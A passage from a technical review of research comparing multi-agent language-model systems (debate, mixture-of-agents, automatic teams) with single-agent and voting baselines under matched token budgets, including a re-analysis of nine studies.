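| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% | 27.8% |

Finance questions split easily into parallel tasks, so one agent can read regulatory news while another searches company filings and a third looks at operations. But crafting an item takes a few steps, each of which depends on the last. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the blocks into place and crafts the wall. The centralized team assigned one agent to the recipe and another to the inventory, which every agent could already see, so only the third agent did necessary work.

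Decentralized teams scored highest on Workbench (66.4%) and slightly higher than the single agent on BrowseComp-Plus (34.7%). On PlanCraft, every multi-agent arrangement scored at least 22 points lower than the single agent.

Kim and colleagues report these changes as percentages of the single agent's score. This can mislead, because a gain from a low starting score produces a larger percentage than a loss of the same number of points from a high one. Their largest gain, 80.8%, is 28 points on Finance Agent, and their largest loss, 70.0%, is 40 points on PlanCraft. For the centralized arrangement, the six changes average +1.2% when measured as percentages but −1.6 points when measured in points.

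Some of the paper's overall figures also seem to predate the added benchmarks. It gives overall success rates of 46.6% for the single agent and 46.3% for the centralized arrangement, but these are the averages for the original four benchmarks. The averages across all six are 45.5% and 44.0%.

The independent arrangement is at a disadvantage to an ordinary vote because it does not compare its three outputs, so a correct answer can reach the grader alongside two wrong ones. Its results are therefore weak evidence of how well a sampled baseline would do.

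Kim and colleagues also report that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, but that number is an estimate of extra work based on tokens in the transcripts. The independent agents failed 63% of tasks, 1.2 times the single agent's 53%.

### How equal the limits were

Kim and colleagues describe the budgets as matched, at an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt, but other numbers in their paper contradict this. The multi-agent arrangements took 1.6 to 6.2 times as many turns as the single agent, and Kim and colleagues also describe these ratios as token budgets. The centralized arrangement had almost the same overall success rate as the single agent but less than a third as many successes per thousand tokens, so it must have used about three times as many tokens.

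The appendix also lists unequal step limits. The single agent could take at most 10 steps, the decentralized arrangement 27, and the centralized one 45 (three agents, five rounds and three steps per round) plus its orchestrator's steps. The main text, however, says the single agent received more steps to compensate.

If the single agent did have fewer steps, that could explain part of the multi-agent teams' gain on Finance Agent, where more searches help, but not their losses on PlanCraft, where they did worse with more turns. The losses are therefore better evidence about coordination than the gains are.

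The two added benchmarks provide weaker evidence than the others because each configuration attempted only 20 of their tasks. The 95% interval for a single result extends about 20 percentage points either way. All eight models attempted the same 20 tasks, so averaging their results narrows the interval less than if each had attempted different ones.

### A threshold for adding agents

Kim and colleagues propose that adding agents rarely helps once a single agent solves more than about 45% of the tasks. This rule matched the outcome in 15 of 16 model-benchmark pairs on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. The version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026), calls the threshold "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle".

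The statistical support is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. The paper cites a p-value of 0.004 from a test that accounts for having only six benchmarks, but that value is for the single agent's accuracy on its own. The term is positive, so it shows only that systems score higher on tasks where a single agent also does well. The term that would show additional agents helping less as single-agent accuracy rises is not significant (p = 0.105). A related term is significant (p = 0.030) and indicates that the arrangements with the most error amplification do worse where the single agent does well.

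Chance can also produce such a pattern. With only 20 tasks, a single agent can score unusually high or low by luck, which makes the multi-agent system look worse or better by comparison.

Fu and colleagues' results do not follow the rule. Their single agent scored far above 45% on HumanEval, BBH and IFEval, yet debate, EvoAgent and ChatEval each scored about 10 to 22 points higher than it on one of these benchmarks. On GAIA with Qwen3-32B, the single agent scored well below 45%, and every multi-agent design did worse. The rule may not apply to HumanEval and BBH, which need little interaction with an environment, but Kim and colleagues intended it for tasks like GAIA.

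Kim and colleagues also fitted a formula to predict which arrangement will do best. Kim and Liu (2026), in *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, say it picks the best one for "87% of unseen tasks". In the paper, the 87% refers to configurations left out of the fitting but drawn from the same benchmarks, which is an easier test than a new kind of task. When Kim and colleagues tried three newer models on BrowseComp-Plus, the formula predicted that the hybrid arrangement would do best for all three, but it was not the best for any of them.

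## Comparisons with the same token budget

Systems with the same model and tools can still use different amounts of computation. Five agents that debate for three rounds make 15 model calls, and a single agent could also improve with 15 calls, for instance by generating 15 answers and choosing the most common one. Researchers use a matched-budget baseline to separate the gains from communication between agents from the gains from using more computation.

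### What "the same budget" can mean

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, lists six resources that a comparison can hold equal:

- thinking tokens, the reasoning that a model generates before its answer
- all tokens, both input and output, across every call
- money
- time, either added up over all calls or measured from start to finish
- independent samples, the number of answers generated without sight of any other
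- tool calls, including searches and runs of a test suite

The choice changes the baseline a great deal. Suppose five agents debate for three rounds, with 800-token prompts and 200-token answers, and each agent reads the other four answers between rounds. The table shows how many independent answers a single model could generate with the same budget.

| Resource held equal | Independent answers |
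|---|---|
| Independent samples | 5 |
| Output tokens | 15 |
| Money, if output costs five times as much as input | 19 |
| All tokens | 23 |

Matching elapsed time doesn't determine how many answers a vote should include. If calls can run in parallel, a vote takes one step regardless of the number of answers, while the debate takes three, one per round. A fairer comparison on elapsed time might be between the debate and a single model that reasons for three times as long.

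Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* lists shorter waiting times as an advantage of parallel agents, but attributes many of their accuracy gains to extra tokens. Its example is Anthropic's multi-agent research system, which outperformed a single Claude Opus 4 by 90.2% on an internal test.

### The cost of a debate in independent answers

The 23 in the table comes from a formula in *PACE*. Let K be the number of agents, T the number of rounds, c the tokens in a prompt and ℓ the tokens in an answer.

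1. Each agent makes one call per round, so there are KT calls, which cost KT(c + ℓ) tokens.
2. From the second round on, each agent also reads the K − 1 answers that the others gave in the previous round. Over T − 1 rounds, this adds (T − 1)K(K − 1)ℓ tokens.
3. One independent answer costs c + ℓ tokens. Dividing the total by this gives the number of answers that cost as much as the debate.

With r = ℓ/(c + ℓ), the share of a sample's tokens that is completion:

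k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

With r = 0.2, a debate among five agents over three rounds uses as many tokens as 15 + 40 × 0.2 = 23 answers. If the prompt is short and the answers are long, so that r is 0.8, the same debate uses as many tokens as 47 answers. If agents reread the whole discussion, with all five answers from every earlier round repeated, the total at r = 0.2 rises from 23 to 30. A final call to a judge or aggregator would add more tokens.

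Many papers give the voting baseline one answer for each agent in the debate. In the example, the baseline therefore votes over five answers and uses less than a quarter of the debate's tokens.

### Which differences count

Matching systems exactly on every resource is impossible, so *PACE* proposes a rule that does not require it. Researchers choose which resources to compare before they see any results. A multi-agent system gets credit for a gain only if it beats a baseline that used at least as much of those resources. If a baseline that used no more scores at least as high, it rules out a gain. Any other result is inconclusive.

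If a single-agent baseline matches a multi-agent debate while using fewer tokens, the best single-agent method can also match it with the same token budget, because it could leave the extra tokens unused. But if the debate beats a baseline that used fewer tokens, the extra tokens might explain the whole lead.

Under this rule, the tests by Fu and colleagues show no gain from debate on GSM8K, where debate used more tokens than the single agent and scored slightly lower. EvoAgent scored higher overall but also used more tokens, so the tests don't show whether its lead would hold with the same token budget. Both conclusions depend on how reliable the measured scores are.

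A vote over the debate's own first-round answers can always serve as a baseline that uses fewer tokens, because the agents write those answers before reading one another's work and the debate generates them anyway. A gain counts only against the baseline tested, and some other single-agent method with the same budget might still do better.

### Holding thinking tokens equal

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave single-agent and multi-agent systems the same limit on thinking tokens, ranging from 100 to 10,000 per question. They used Qwen3-30B-A3B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The questions came from FRAMES and MuSiQue, two datasets whose questions require combining several facts. From MuSiQue, they kept only the questions that need four facts. The prompts contained no documents, so the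 models had to answer from memory.

The single agent makes one call with the whole budget. The five multi-agent designs divide the budget among their agents:

- Sequential: a planner breaks the question into ordered steps, a different worker handles each one, and an aggregator writes the answer.
- Subtask-parallel: a planner sets independent subtasks, which workers solve at the same time.
- Parallel-roles: two solvers, a fact extractor and a skeptic all work on the full question.
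- Debate: two agents answer, each criticises the other's answer, and a judge picks one of the results.
- Ensemble: several workers answer independently and a judge picks the best answer.

None of these uses voting, so the study compares agents to a single long answer rather than to self-consistency. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the eight model-dataset pairs.

| Thinking tokens allowed | Single agent | Sequential | Subtask-parallel | Parallel-roles | Debate | Ensemble |
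|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 32.2 | 36.3 | 37.0 | 28.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 34.2 | 36.5 | 38.0 | 31.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 36.9 | 38.1 | 38.8 | 33.3 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 38.9 | 38.3 | 39.8 | 40.3 | 37.2 |
| 5,000 | 42.7 | 38.6 | 39.6 | 41.7 | 42.0 | 41.1 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 39.9 | 42.3 | 42.0 | 42.0 |

The single agent has the highest average at every budget of 500 tokens or more, although three of the designs are within a point of it at 10,000. Debate leads by 8 points at 100 tokens, a budget that Tran and Kiela discount as too small for useful reasoning. Most of that lead also comes from the two Gemini models, with which debate is ahead by an average of 13.8 points. Its average lead is 2.2 points with the other two models, whose software enforces the token limit exactly.

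The published confidence intervals are too narrow to judge these differences. For Qwen3's single agent on MuSiQue at 1,000 tokens, the interval runs from 26.0% to 27.1%, but task-sampling error on the 1,175 questions is about 2.5 points either way. An error analysis in the appendix allows a better test, because it counts the questions that only one system got right. With Qwen3, the single agent alone was right on 96 questions and Sequential alone on 60. By a sign test, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 0.5% of the time if the two were equally accurate. With Gemini 2.5 Flash the split was 124 to 72, which is even less likely. The single agent's lead over Sequential on this dataset is therefore unlikely to be due to chance.

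The single agent still outscored Sequential after Gemini 2.5 Flash rephrased every MuSiQue question. With the same model answering and a budget of 1,000 tokens, the single agent scored 35.8% and Sequential 30.8%.

The grader was a language model that checked whether the response contained the reference answer. In the main text the grader is a separate model, but in the appendix each model grades its own answers. If the appendix is right, comparisons between models are doubtful, since a weak model is probably also a weak grader. Comparisons between designs that use the same model are safer because the same grader scored them all.

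### Requested and actual use

The token limits in this experiment are maximums, and the single agent usually used far fewer tokens than the higher limits allowed. With Qwen3 on MuSiQue and a limit of 10,000 tokens, it used 1,462 on average, while debate used 4,465 and the ensemble 6,230. The single agent still had the highest score of the three. Under the *PACE* rule, this result is stronger evidence against a multi-agent gain than if all three had used the same number of tokens. The count also excludes the tokens agents read in one another's messages, which favours the multi-agent designs.

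The 1,000-token limit gives the cleanest comparison. With the two open models, the single agent scored 5.1 points higher on average than debate, even though it used 519 to 916 tokens and debate used almost exactly 1,000.

Gemini's figures are harder to interpret. Google's documentation describes the thinking budget as a guide, and the model can use more or fewer tokens than the budget. The table shows the average number of thinking tokens that Google's interface reported for Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue, where debate did better than the single agent at every budget.

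| Tokens requested | Single agent, reported tokens | Single agent, accuracy | Debate, reported tokens | Debate, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 84 | 30.8% | 310 | 41.2% |
| 500 | 442 | 39.1% | 310 | 43.5% |
| 1,000 | 816 | 41.3% | 661 | 44.4% |
| 10,000 | 1,522 | 42.8% | 6,615 | 45.8% |

At the smallest budget, debate used 3.7 times as many tokens as the single agent. The reported count was 310 tokens whether the request was for 100 or 500, so Gemini probably applies a minimum to each call, which a design with several calls gets several times. With a budget of 10,000 tokens, debate used more than four times as many as the single agent, so it is unclear whether its three-point lead came from the design or the extra tokens.

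In the two middle rows, debate scored higher than the single agent with fewer reported tokens. This may not be a real gain, because the reported counts do not match the reasoning text that Gemini returned. Judging by the length of that text, debate produced about 760 tokens at the 1,000-token setting and the single agent about 390. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the reported count can instead be higher than the visible text suggests. At a requested 10,000 tokens, the interface reported 1,687 for the single agent, but the visible text was only about 359. Nobody outside Google can tell which count is closer to the computation performed, so Tran and Kiela compare systems by requested budget.

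They also tried prompting the single agent to reason for longer by listing ambiguities and weighing at least two interpretations before answering. With Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue, this raised the single agent's accuracy at 5,000 tokens from 41.9% to 45.5%, compared with 47.0% for debate. Part of debate's advantage in this test therefore seems to have come from getting the model to use more of its token budget. The prompt did not consistently help the open models.

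With no limit on thinking, the single agent and Sequential effectively tied on four of five Gemini versions, including Gemini 3 Pro Preview, with the single agent ahead by 0.2 to 0.3 points. On the fifth version, the single agent led by 3.9 points.

Even 10,000 tokens is a small budget for work that people usually divide among agents, such as reading dozens of documents. The questions here did not need that many, since the single agent's average accuracy barely rose after 1,000 tokens. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about tasks that approach or exceed the limit of a single model's context, the text it can take into account at once.

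### The information argument

Tran and Kiela also give a theoretical reason to expect the single agent to do at least as well. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything a single agent can see, including its own earlier reasoning, and M the messages that agents pass on in a multi-agent system. The agents write M on the basis of C. The data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, holds that processing data cannot add information about something else:

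I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

Here I(Y; C) is the amount of information that C carries about Y. Accuracy follows the same order because anyone who has C could write the messages M and then apply the multi-agent system's rule for turning M into an answer. The best possible guess from C is therefore at least as accurate as the best possible guess from M.

The argument assumes a reader that makes perfect use of its context, which no language model does. It also leaves out the computation that reasoning requires. The digits of a large number determine its prime factors, so a message that names the factors adds no information, but it saves the reader the work of finding them. Messages between agents could help in the same way. The inequality would hold at any token budget, so it cannot predict which system makes better use of 1,000 tokens.

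Tran and Kiela corrupted Qwen3's reasoning before it wrote its answer, to test what happens when a model uses its context badly. When they replaced 30% of the reasoning tokens with random ones, the single agent scored 24.3% on MuSiQue and Sequential scored 21.7%. At 70%, Sequential led by 22.5% to 20.0%, the largest multi-agent lead in 12 such tests. Sequential also led by 1.1 points when they masked 70% of the tokens, but the single agent led in every test that added irrelevant sentences.

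These results fit the prediction, but the set-up helps Sequential. The corruption affected only the reasoning, so the written results Sequential's workers passed on remained intact. A long, confusing document would not necessarily have the same effect, because every agent that needed it would have to read it.

### Two tests on MMLU-Pro that disagree

A vote over several answers is a stronger baseline than one long answer. Two studies compared voting with debate and mixture-of-agents on MMLU-Pro. In mixture-of-agents, several copies of a model answer a question, and each later layer of copies reads the previous layer's answers and writes improved ones. After the last layer, a single model call produces the final answer.

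*PACE*, which also re-analyses nine published studies, compared debate with voting on 250 questions, using the small model Llama 3.1 8B. For the voting baseline, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi drew 16 independent answers to each question and plotted the accuracy of votes over 1 to 16 of them against the tokens used. A debate with five agents and three rounds scored 56.7% and used 19,571 tokens per question, about as many as 22 independent answers would use. The vote over 16 answers scored about 58% with 13,982 tokens.

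Debate was 1.5 points below the curve, with a 95% interval from 6.5 points below to 3.5 above, so the result is consistent with a modest gain or a larger loss. Mixture-of-agents was 7.2 points below, and its interval, from 11.8 to 2.8 points below, excludes zero.

The agents seem to have gained little from one another's messages. In a placebo version, each agent received answers to a different question instead of its peers' messages, and accuracy was 55.0%, 1.7 points lower than in the real debate. By the end of the debate, all five agents agreed on a wrong answer for 16.4% of questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent answers. Voting on the first-round answers and skipping the other two rounds would have used 78% fewer tokens and lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, well within the margin of error.

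Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, reached the opposite conclusion with Llama 3.1 70B and 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions. They varied the number of agents, rounds, layers and samples, using up to about 20 times the compute of a single answer, and took the best result for each method.

| Method | Best setting | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | | 64.3% |
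| Self-consistency | 10 answers | 68.7% |
| Debate | 4 agents, 2 rounds | 70.0% |
| Mixture-of-agents | 5 copies, 4 layers | 71.4% |

Debate scored 1.3 points higher than self-consistency, and mixture-of-agents scored 2.7 points higher. Each score has a margin of error of about three points. If the results are treated as independent, the two leads are only 0.6 and 1.3 standard errors. A paired comparison would be more precise, but the paper does not report one. Choosing each method's best setting on the same questions used to score it also biases the scores upward. Debate and mixture-of-agents each have two settings to vary and self-consistency has one, so they probably had more chances to score high by luck.

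The two studies also measure resource use differently. Wunderlich and colleagues estimate running time on eight Nvidia processors from the arithmetic involved and the time needed to move the model's weights out of memory. A model reads the tokens of a prompt together, but it has to fetch its weights again for each token it writes. With the published settings, writing a token takes about 12.5 times as long as reading one. The debate in the earlier example would then take as long as 17 independent answers instead of 23. A debate's additional tokens are mostly read rather than written, so a time budget favours it more than a token budget does.

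The best vote also used only ten answers, so it had a smaller budget than the best mixture-of-agents run, which made 16 calls. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi therefore classes both gains as undetermined. However, Wunderlich and colleagues found that self-consistency levelled off at around ten answers, so a larger vote might not have closed the gap.

The studies broadly agree on debate, since a gain of 1.3 points lies inside the *PACE* interval, but they conflict on mixture-of-agents. Model size alone is not a convincing explanation. Although a small model may be bad at combining other answers, Wunderlich and colleagues report the same overall pattern when they repeat their tests with Llama 3.1 8B. The studies also differ in setup and scoring. *PACE* used two layers, while the best setting in Wunderlich and colleagues' tests had four. *PACE* also counted unreadable final answers as wrong, whereas Wunderlich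 and colleagues had the model choose the most probable option, which always yields an answer. Neither study varied these factors one at a time.

The budget matters in both studies. Wunderlich and colleagues recommend self-consistency when the budget is at most three times that of a single answer. They also found that a larger model could be a better use of the budget than more calls. The 70B model scored 64.3% with a single answer, while the 8B model stayed below 53% with every method, even in settings that used a larger budget.

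### Evidence split between agents

In all these tests, every agent starts with the same question and knowledge. *PACE* also includes a test in which no agent has all the facts, based on the "hidden profile" tasks that psychologists use to study group decisions. Five agents must choose the best of four candidates. They all see four facts that favour a wrong candidate, and each also sees two of six further facts that favour the right one. An agent that combines all the facts should choose correctly.

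| Method | Accuracy | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| One call with all the facts | 92.5% | 777 |
| Vote of 5, partial facts | 7.7% | 3,965 |
| Vote of 30, partial facts | 1.0% | 23,002 |
| Debate, partial facts | 18.2% | 23,604 |
| Placebo debate, partial facts | 24.8% | 34,819 |

Debate beats voting here by 17 points while using almost the same number of tokens. Voting fails because each agent's partial information favors the wrong candidate, so adding votes only makes a wrong majority more likely. But debate also scores below the 25% expected from random guessing, and below the placebo in which agents read messages from other tasks. Its lead over voting is therefore not good evidence that the agents combined their facts.

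One reason, seen in the transcripts, is that all the agents disclosed all their private facts in only 6% of tasks. Another is that agreement kept agents on the wrong answer. In a further set of runs, an agent whose four peers had also chosen the wrong candidate abandoned that choice 4% of the time after reading their messages, and 63% of the time after reading irrelevant ones. The irrelevant messages left the agents closer to guessing.

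Putting every fact into one prompt gave by far the best result. Splitting the evidence makes sense only if something prevents that, such as privacy rules or more text than one model can handle.

### When communication can add information

*PACE* states the general condition as a theorem. If the agents' private evidence, taken together, gives no information about the answer beyond what they all share, then discussion cannot add any. The evidence must be taken together because it may be informative only in combination. For example, if three agents each hold one random binary digit and must say whether the number of ones is odd, the three digits together determine the answer even though any two reveal nothing about it.

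Like Tran and Kiela's argument, the theorem is about information, so it does not rule out that discussion helps a model reason. It does identify split evidence as one case where communication could achieve something that more thinking about the shared prompt could not. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi names two other ways communication could help.

An outside check, such as a compiler or a test suite, can block bad changes to an answer. In the ChatEval run that Fu and colleagues traced, discussion corrected 6 wrong answers and spoiled 36 correct ones. A check that let all six corrections through would have had to block more than 30 of the 36 harmful changes for discussion to raise accuracy. In a fair comparison, the single agent has the same check. *PACE* reports a small trial in which debate with a checker scored 8.7 points above a placebo on 80 programming tasks with split information. The interval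 ran from 1.3 points below the placebo to 18.8 above it.

The other approach is to combine models that make different mistakes. If the correctness of any two of K answers has correlation ρ, averaging them reduces random error as much as averaging K/(1 + (K − 1)ρ) independent answers. Five answers with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 1.7 independent ones, and five with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to 2.8. In *PACE*, mixing Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen2.5 7B lowered the correlation by 0.175 but raised the accuracy of a vote by only 0.3 points. Different models can vote without reading one another's answers, so the baseline for a mixed team is a vote among those same models.

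## Published multi-agent gains checked against stronger baselines

A multi-agent system's gain is its score minus a baseline's, so a stronger baseline can shrink the gain or turn it into a loss. Several research groups have rerun published methods alongside stronger single-agent baselines, and Sajjadi Mohammadabadi has combined results from nine studies.

### Simple retries and debate settings

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*, tested three high-scoring agents on HumanEval. All three run a draft program on the examples in the task description. If the draft fails, LDB debugs it, LATS explores alternative versions and Reflexion writes down what went wrong before trying again. The researchers compared them with three much simpler agents:

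- Retry calls the model again, up to five times, until a program passes the examples.
- Warming does the same but raises the temperature from 0 to 0.5 along the way.
- Escalation starts with a small model and moves to a more expensive one after each failure.

The warming baseline's accuracy did not differ significantly from that of the best published agent. Reflexion and LDB cost over 50% more than warming, and LATS cost over 50 times as much. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no paper that had compared a new HumanEval agent with any of these baselines. They left open whether debugging and reflection help on harder programming tasks, such as those in SWE-bench.

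*Should we be going MAD?* (2023) showed how much debate scores depend on the settings. In one method, Multi-Persona, an "angel" and a "devil" argue for different answers and a judge decides. Raising the maximum number of rounds from two to three lowered its accuracy from 46% to 39% on CosmosQA, a reading benchmark, but raised it from 68% to 71% on MedQA, a set of medical questions. Reporting only the best setting can therefore overstate how well debate works.

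### The same debate score as a gain and a loss

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared debate with two baselines on seven benchmarks, using two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows averages over the 14 model-benchmark pairs.

| Method | Accuracy | Debate's lead over it |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 67.0% | +4.5 points |
| Vote over five answers | 74.7% | −3.1 points |
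| Debate, five agents and two rounds of revision | 71.5% | |

The vote uses the debate's first-round answers, so it takes less compute than the debate. Longer debates were less accurate. With Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy fell from 73.8% after two rounds of revision to 70.5% after five.

Debate's 3.1-point deficit comes almost entirely from two benchmarks, a set of plain arithmetic problems and GSM8K. Qwen2.5-7B scored 99% on the arithmetic problems with voting and 76% with debate, and this one comparison accounts for about half of the deficit. On the other five benchmarks, debate and voting differ by less than 0.1 points on average. Debate scored higher in six of the 14 comparisons, voting in seven, and they tied in one.

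The single-answer baseline also looks too low in one follow-up test. Qwen2.5-32B scored 75.7% on GSM8K with one answer, less than the 87.1% scored by the smaller Qwen2.5-7B. A vote over the larger model's answers scored 94.3%. Grading may have failed to extract many of the single answers. If the vote excluded answers that couldn't be extracted, part of its gain came from better answer extraction.

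Choi and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation. They represent an agent's belief as a set of counts for each possible answer, and assume that the agent adds its peers' answers to those counts. Suppose an agent has a count of 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one, so its belief in the right answer is 60%. It then reads five peer answers, each with a 60% chance of being right. On average, three are right and two are wrong, so the counts become 6 and 4 and the belief stays at 60%. The belief is therefore a martingale, meaning that its expected next value equals its current value. Voting can still raise accuracy, because the most frequent of several answers is right more often than a typical single answer.

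The model only counts answers, so it leaves out the main reason to expect debate to work, that an agent might recognise a good argument. In another experiment, the researchers used the reference answers to stop agents from abandoning a correct answer. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's average to as much as 83.6%, against 76.9% for the vote, but it requires knowing the answers in advance. A practical substitute, in which agents adopted the majority's answer 30% of the time, reached at most 76.3%.

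### How much of the difference comes from the prompt

In *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025) ran five debate methods on nine benchmarks with four models. They adjusted the methods to make about six model calls per question. The table counts how often a debate method scored higher than each baseline, using their published scores for GPT-4o-mini.

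| Baseline | Debate scores higher |
|---|---|
| One direct answer | 32 of 45 comparisons |
| One step-by-step answer | 5 of 45 |
| Vote over step-by-step answers | 3 of 35 |

The paper gives the first count as 34. The last row has fewer comparisons because the researchers did not use voting on the two programming benchmarks, where correct programs can differ. Across the four models, no debate method was significantly better than a single step-by-step answer in more than 20% of the 36 model-benchmark pairs.

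The prompt accounts for part of this reversal. Adding "Let's think step by step" raised GPT-4o-mini's single-answer score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, from 65.3% to 80.7%. Two of the five debate methods, Society of Minds and ChatEval, do not ask for step-by-step answers, and both improved when Zhang and colleagues added the instruction. The original comparison put those two at a disadvantage unrelated to debate. However, the other three methods already asked for step-by-step reasoning and did no better against the baseline.

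### Teams designed by software

*The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested six frameworks, including AFlow, that automatically design or choose a team of agents. The baseline was a vote over five step-by-step answers from the same model. The tests used GPT-4o, GPT-5, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 2.5 Pro, though not every model ran on every benchmark. The averages below cover only the automatic frameworks.

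| Benchmark | One answer | Vote over five | Automatic teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 71.8% | 73.8% | 72.8% |
| HLE-Maths (research-level mathematics) | 16.8% | 19.4% | 19.4% |
| SWE-bench Lite (software repair) | 31.0% | 35.7% | 24.6% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (finding facts) | 73.7% | 75.9% | 68.2% |
| SMFR (stock-trading puzzles) | 29.2% | 35.1% | 29.8% |

The agent teams often did little more than vote. Seven of the 14 final workflows from AFlow's search just ran one prompt three times and combined the answers. In DyLAN, which selects agents from a pool of specialists, the agents agreed immediately in about 70% of cases with GPT-4o and over 90% with GPT-5. The score was 54.4% when every agent had the same general role and 53.4% when the agents had specialist roles.

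The baseline scores are probably too high because the single-answer and voting rows report the best score from several entries, one for each framework's experiments. If six entries differ only by chance, the best is expected to exceed their average by 1.27 standard deviations, or about 2.5 points if the standard deviation is 2 points.

The software-repair result is also hard to interpret. Five code changes will seldom be identical, and voting among five different ones is the same as picking one at random. Yet the vote raised GPT-5's score from 43.9% to 57.1%, so the system must have chosen among them some other way. If it used test results, the score would be closer to pass@5 than to pass@1.

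Jwalapuram and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that automatic teams "consistently underperform" the vote. On GPQA-Diamond with GPT-OSS-120B, DyLAN scored 75.7% and the vote 71.5%, and DyLAN cost less than half as much. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, DyLAN scored 87.3% and the vote 83.1%, again at a lower cost. Both leads are about seven questions out of 166, so they could be due to chance, as could many of the results where a team scored below the vote.

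### Nine studies in one analysis

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi sorts comparisons into four classes. Three use the single-pass, sampled and matched-budget baselines introduced earlier. In the fourth, the frontier comparison, researchers measure the baseline at a range of budgets and compare the systems at similar budgets.

The classes describe how a comparison is designed and don't rank baselines by strength. For example, a vote over five answers can be harder to beat than one long answer with a matched token limit.

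The re-analysis covers 516 multi-agent configurations from the four studies of debate and automatic teams above, the studies by Tran and Kiela, Kim and colleagues, and Wunderlich and colleagues, and two other papers. *MAS-Orchestra* (2026) introduced one of the automatic frameworks, and *Revisiting Multi-Agent Debate as Test-Time Scaling* (2025) limited debate and voting to 16 answers each. Differences in the table are in percentage points, and a negative number means that the multi-agent systems scored lower.

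| Study | Configurations | Against a single pass | Against a stronger baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 180 | −5.8 | −7.3 |
| Jwalapuram and colleagues | 107 | −0.7 | −4.1 |
| Tran and Kiela | 96 | not reported | −0.7 |
| *Revisiting Multi-Agent Debate* | 42 | not reported | −2.1 |
| *MAS-Orchestra* | 29 | −2.8 | −7.0 |
| *Should we be going MAD?* | 28 | 0.0 | −2.1 |
| Kim and colleagues | 18 | not reported | −4.2 |
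| Choi and colleagues | 14 | +4.5 | −3.1 |
| Wunderlich and colleagues | 2 | not reported | +2.0 |

Across the 474 comparisons with sampled or matched-budget baselines, the multi-agent systems scored 4.2 points lower on average, or 3.8 points lower when each study has equal weight. The deficit was 5.1 points against sampled baselines and 1.2 points against matched-budget ones, but the matched-budget comparisons come from only two studies.

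The studies report both a single-pass and a sampled baseline for 318 configurations. The multi-agent system beat the single pass in 123 of them, but in 53 of those 123 it did not beat the sampled baseline. Only 15 of these 53 gains over the single pass were large enough to rule out chance. Some of the 53 would probably also have disappeared if the single pass had been run again, because selecting configurations that beat the 
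single pass favors those where the single pass scored low by chance.

How far a gain shrinks depends only on how much sampling helps the single agent:

(debate − vote) − (debate − one answer) = one answer − vote

Replacing the single-pass baseline with the sampled baseline changes the measured multi-agent gain by the difference between the two baselines, regardless of the debate score. The sampled baseline beat the single pass in 64 of 72 cases, so most gains were necessarily smaller when measured against it. The gain over the sampled baseline is the better measure of whether communication helped.

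The budget rule described earlier gives a more cautious count than the averages. It rules out a gain in 356 of the 516 configurations (69%), counts a gain in 51 (10%) and leaves the other 109 inconclusive.

### How far the average can be trusted

The nine studies are not a random sample of research on multi-agent systems. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi describes six of them as sceptical audits and chose the first five without a search protocol. A collection of papers that introduce new methods would probably have a higher average because their authors want the methods to succeed.

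The study by Zhang and colleagues accounts for 35% of the configurations and has the largest deficit. Without it, the average deficit against stronger baselines falls from 4.2 points to 2.9. The average against a single pass changes more, from a deficit of 3.2 points to about half a point.

The 474 comparisons also share only 149 baselines, so a voting baseline that scores high by chance can make several debate methods look worse. If five methods are compared with the same baseline, and all six scores have independent random errors of the same size, any two of the five differences have a correlation of 0.5. The variance of their average is then 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3 times what it would be if each method had its own baseline, so ignoring the sharing underestimates the margin of error by about 40%.

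The smallest deficit, in Tran and Kiela's study, becomes a gain if their Sequential design is not counted as multi-agent. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi notes that this design is really one line of reasoning. Leaving it out changes the study's average from −0.7 points to +0.2 and raises the overall deficit slightly, to 4.5 points.

A statistical model that allows for differences between studies gives a similar result. When the single-agent baseline scores 50%, the model's average effect corresponds to a multi-agent score of about 45%, with a 95% interval from 42% to 48%. The interval for a new study is wider, from 37% to 53%, so a real gain in some new setting would be consistent with the re-analysis. The average effect stays negative when any one study is left out, but its interval includes zero if errors are strongly correlated within each study.

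### The case for multi-agent systems

Defenders of multi-agent systems can object that these studies tested a narrow set of designs. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026) reviewed 141 studies and found that in most of them, every agent reads every other agent's full answer and a vote settles the result. Researchers adopted this pattern by convention, not because systematic comparisons favoured it.

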